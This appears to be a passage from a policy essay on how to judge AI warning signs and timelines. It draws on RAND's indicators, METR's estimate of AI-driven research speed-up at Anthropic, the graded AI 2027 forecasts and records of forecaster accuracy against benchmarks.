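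The first entry, which describes AI performance on ARC-AGI-2 as "well below expert level", was doubtful from the start. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles designed to defeat memorisation. Elsewhere in the same report, the RAND team gives scores of roughly 85 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, as of 20 February. People who tried the puzzles for the test's makers averaged about 60 percent. The team had these figures but printed an outdated summary, which is easy to do when an entry has no score or date.

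Results on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, then made the other half of the entry out of date. Todd reports that the top score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. That month an AI also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, although confirming the solution could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. An AI cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved, so these solutions are more direct evidence on the question about reasoning than any benchmark score, though they do not settle it for fields where answers are harder to check.

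The best evidence on AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It found that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. RAND's entry about people directing strategy may still be correct, but it would not have prepared a reader for this acceleration.

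The economic entry has held up best, though the table measures only productivity and adoption and omits AI companies' revenue, which has moved faster. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. An official who watched only national statistics would have thought little was happening.

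The computing entry shows the opposite risk. If METR is right that computing did not cause the acceleration, an official who tracked only the cost of training runs would have missed the year's most important change. On sensitive capabilities, OpenAI had, as a precaution, treated one of its models as highly capable in cyberattacks two months before RAND's table appeared.

RAND chose its domains well. It called AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator, and that area has since changed the most. However, the table gives no thresholds, dates or owners, so readers can judge whether the descriptions of the five signs are out of date, but not whether any of the signs has appeared.

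### Have RAND's two triggers gone off?

RAND proposed reassessing long timelines if AI completes multi-week software projects alone or automates over half of AI research. Both triggers sound clear.

Different measures produce very different results on the first. METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14.5-hour tasks half the time. For an 80 percent success rate, Todd reports a best figure of three hours in April and expected about six by the end of the year. These figures are far short of several weeks. But *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* summarises trials in which AI completed software projects judged to be three to 12 months of work. These projects, such as writing a replacement for an existing program, were easy to check. On an AI research problem, the AI made only as much progress as an expert would in days to a week, partly because it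 chose poor ideas and experiments.

A result of 12 hours was also already close to the longest that METR's test could measure, and longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build, as foxphilip pointed out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The best-known test therefore could not detect when a threshold of several weeks had been reached. RAND's trigger would be usable if it specified the type of project, the success rate and the tester.

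For the second trigger, nobody outside Anthropic has a direct count, but METR's estimates of the pace allow a rough conversion. It runs the earlier table of AI's share of research backwards, with the same crude assumption that Cotra used. If AI has made overall progress p times as fast, then:

share of research done by AI = 1 − 1 ÷ (2p − 1)²

The table counts 80 percent of each acceleration as due to AI, measured in logarithms, so a doubling becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

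| METR's estimate of the pace | Speed-up due to AI | Implied share of research done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest) | 1.08 | 25% |
| 1.4 times (other companies' models included) | 1.31 | 62% |
| 2 times (central) | 1.74 | 84% |
| 2.9 times (highest) | 2.34 | 93% |

The share is well above half in both the central estimate and the estimate that includes other companies' models. The trigger condition has probably been met at Anthropic, though the lowest estimate leaves some doubt.

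Staff surveys earlier in the year were less reliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model, which would mean that AI was doing 75 percent of the work. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the real gain at about 1.6 times, which implies 38 percent. Only the higher estimate would have set off RAND's trigger. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys because people struggle to answer them accurately and the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which was METR's main finding six months later.

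RAND's triggers do not specify who should carry out the reassessment, so no office had to respond when the evidence arrived. The forecasters who did revise their timelines publicly had already committed to numerical forecasts with specific dates.

### AI 2027, graded by the people who wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027, including a takeoff during 2027 from fully automated coding to superintelligence. They published it in April 2025, when 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the first year:

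| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasters judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted. The figure depends on the method of averaging. They averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and they thought it would otherwise count for too much. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They also admitted an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of coding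 tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in their model's central forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph.

In the scenario, the takeoff began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, newer data raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent. Without the allowance for slower growth, that would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028. A later estimate put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Todd, who graded many forecasts, considered that among the most accurate records.

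Their forecasts of particular milestones moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI has moved from about 2027 to about 2030 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Timelines are slightly shorter, and Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
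| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines full automation of coding as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It defines a superhuman AI researcher by the equivalent test for research staff.

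In August the group changed its measures as well as its forecast. It had relied on METR's task lengths, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. They added two measures, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. The speed-up is easy to extrapolate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5, and the gain doubles every four months, then after 16 months the gain is 8 and engineers work nine times as fast.

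The November change was much larger. Because of METR's report, the group concluded that AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the original scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was very unexpected. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4 percent chance.

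When an event happens that a model gave such a low probability, that is evidence against the model. Suppose the forecasters had given a 10 percent chance to a rival account of AI progress under which a speed-up of that size was 40 percent likely. Seeing the speed-up would multiply the odds of the rival account by 0.4 ÷ 0.04, or 10, and raise its probability from 10 to about 53 percent. Lifland and colleagues responded similarly, suggesting several explanations for the model's error without reaching firm conclusions.

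The forecasters may have revised their estimates too much. Their new forecast relies heavily on one redacted assessment of one company, and the low end of that assessment's range is 1.1. Their separate methods also give different median dates for a superhuman AI researcher, from February 2027 to mid-2028. But because they had written down what they expected, anyone can see how much they changed their forecast and why.

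### Signs that could separate two camps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 they and members of the AI 2027 team published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Both groups expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

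The essay describes what the two camps agree on. It does not list signs that would decide between them, but the common ground helps rule some out. If both camps expect benchmarks to saturate, the saturation of FrontierMath is about equally likely under either view and does little to settle the dispute. METR's finding of a large AI-driven speed-up, with no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, is more useful because it is more likely if AI 2027 is broadly right. The lack of any large effect on employment fits the other view somewhat better, though the AI 2027 team did not expect AI to transform the whole economy by 2026 either.

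### Forecasters against benchmarks

Forecasters have made systematic errors about AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by June 2022. Forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best system scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. They overestimated progress, slightly, on only one test, which measured resistance to deliberately misleading images.

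A year later Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023. He and the forecasting site Metaculus did best, followed by the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and then its superforecasters, who had probably underestimated progress throughout. The tournament's median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

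Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in careers related to AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
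| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores fairly well but the wider effects of AI badly, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" that year, and it did. Their poor predictions of wider effects are a problem for planners, because strategies depend more on effects than on scores. Epoch AI suggests gathering more data on real-world effects, because forecasters had fewer good figures on them to extrapolate from.

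In the newest results, AI has again progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI passed the first figure within months and nearly reached the second in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd finds that superforecasters and experts expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since events they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

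Todd blames part of this error on the way people read percentages. Suppose the odds of a correct answer double every two months, starting from a score of 2 percent. The score would then be:

| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% | 95% |

The underlying progress is steady, but the score barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. Someone who starts from month 4 and adds six points every four months would predict 32 percent for month 20. A planner should therefore extrapolate the odds rather than the score, and treat a small rise from a low score as a warning.

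Forecasts of things other than test scores have a middling record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an outside review of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, marks as wrong the series' prediction that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead. Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

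### Three ways for a sign to fail

These records contain three kinds of failure, and each needs a different remedy.

**Watchers missed a sign that had appeared.** In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document added that the company had plausibly passed that threshold. The company had the evidence, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the call was. RAND's entry on ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem on a smaller scale. Publishing the range with the conclusion would have helped in the first case, and publishing a dated score would have helped in the second.

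**The sign appeared but meant less than people expected.** MMLU is the standard example. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and later models scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer distinguished between them. A high score can also mean that a model saw the questions in training. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen them.

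Companies can influence a benchmark in other ways. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking and released a different version. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions run tests with secret questions and tests whose questions are replaced every month.

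A saturated benchmark can mean more than people assume. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas, but AI systems did both in the same year. A planner who had dismissed the benchmark as gamed would have ignored a good warning. Planners can distinguish gaming from real progress by pairing each benchmark with a result that a company could not have prepared for, such as a solution to an open problem.

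**Sometimes a sign appeared and nobody responded.** This happened with the AI milestones on which Sarma and colleagues base their warning against trip wires. A lack of response is hard to interpret, because officials may have considered a sign and reasonably decided to wait. Only a record of who saw the sign and what they decided can distinguish that from neglect.

Better measurement, such as an improved benchmark, fixes only the second failure. Fixing the first requires an outside reader with access to the private evidence, and fixing the third requires a named person who must respond.

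### Can anyone test a planning method?

Dewar and colleagues were right that following one plan cannot prove that a planning method works, because an army cannot go through the same 20 years twice.

A plan contains many smaller claims that planners can test. Each signpost is a prediction that a sign will appear if an assumption fails and probably won't if it holds. With enough signposts, researchers can count how often the signs appear in each case and use those frequencies in Bayes' rule instead of guessed likelihoods. The test is also quicker for AI than it was for the Army, whose assumptions about long-range weapons took decades to fail. Sarma and colleagues' description of AI's mathematical ability lasted a few months.

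Researchers would still need a comparison group. Artner and colleagues propose giving a technique to one group of analysts and not to another, under realistic conditions, because analysts normally work in teams and most past experiments tested individuals. Suppose 30 percent of signposts prove useful when planners choose them without the method, and 50 percent with it. Researchers would then need about 93 signposts in each group, or about ten plans with ten signposts each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The real number would be higher because signposts in the same plan tend to succeed or fail together.

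Governments could afford such a trial. Twenty teams, half of them using the five steps, could each take a published AI strategy and write signposts with deadlines within two years. Judges who did not know which teams had used the method would then score the results. The judges could also make their own list of the assumptions that failed and check how many each team had named beforehand, which would show whether the method helps teams find such assumptions.

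The public records so far are evidence only that some people write predictions clear enough to grade. Forecasters who expect to do badly have little reason to publish a scorecard, so the average accuracy of those who do is probably better than a ministry should expect from its own first list.
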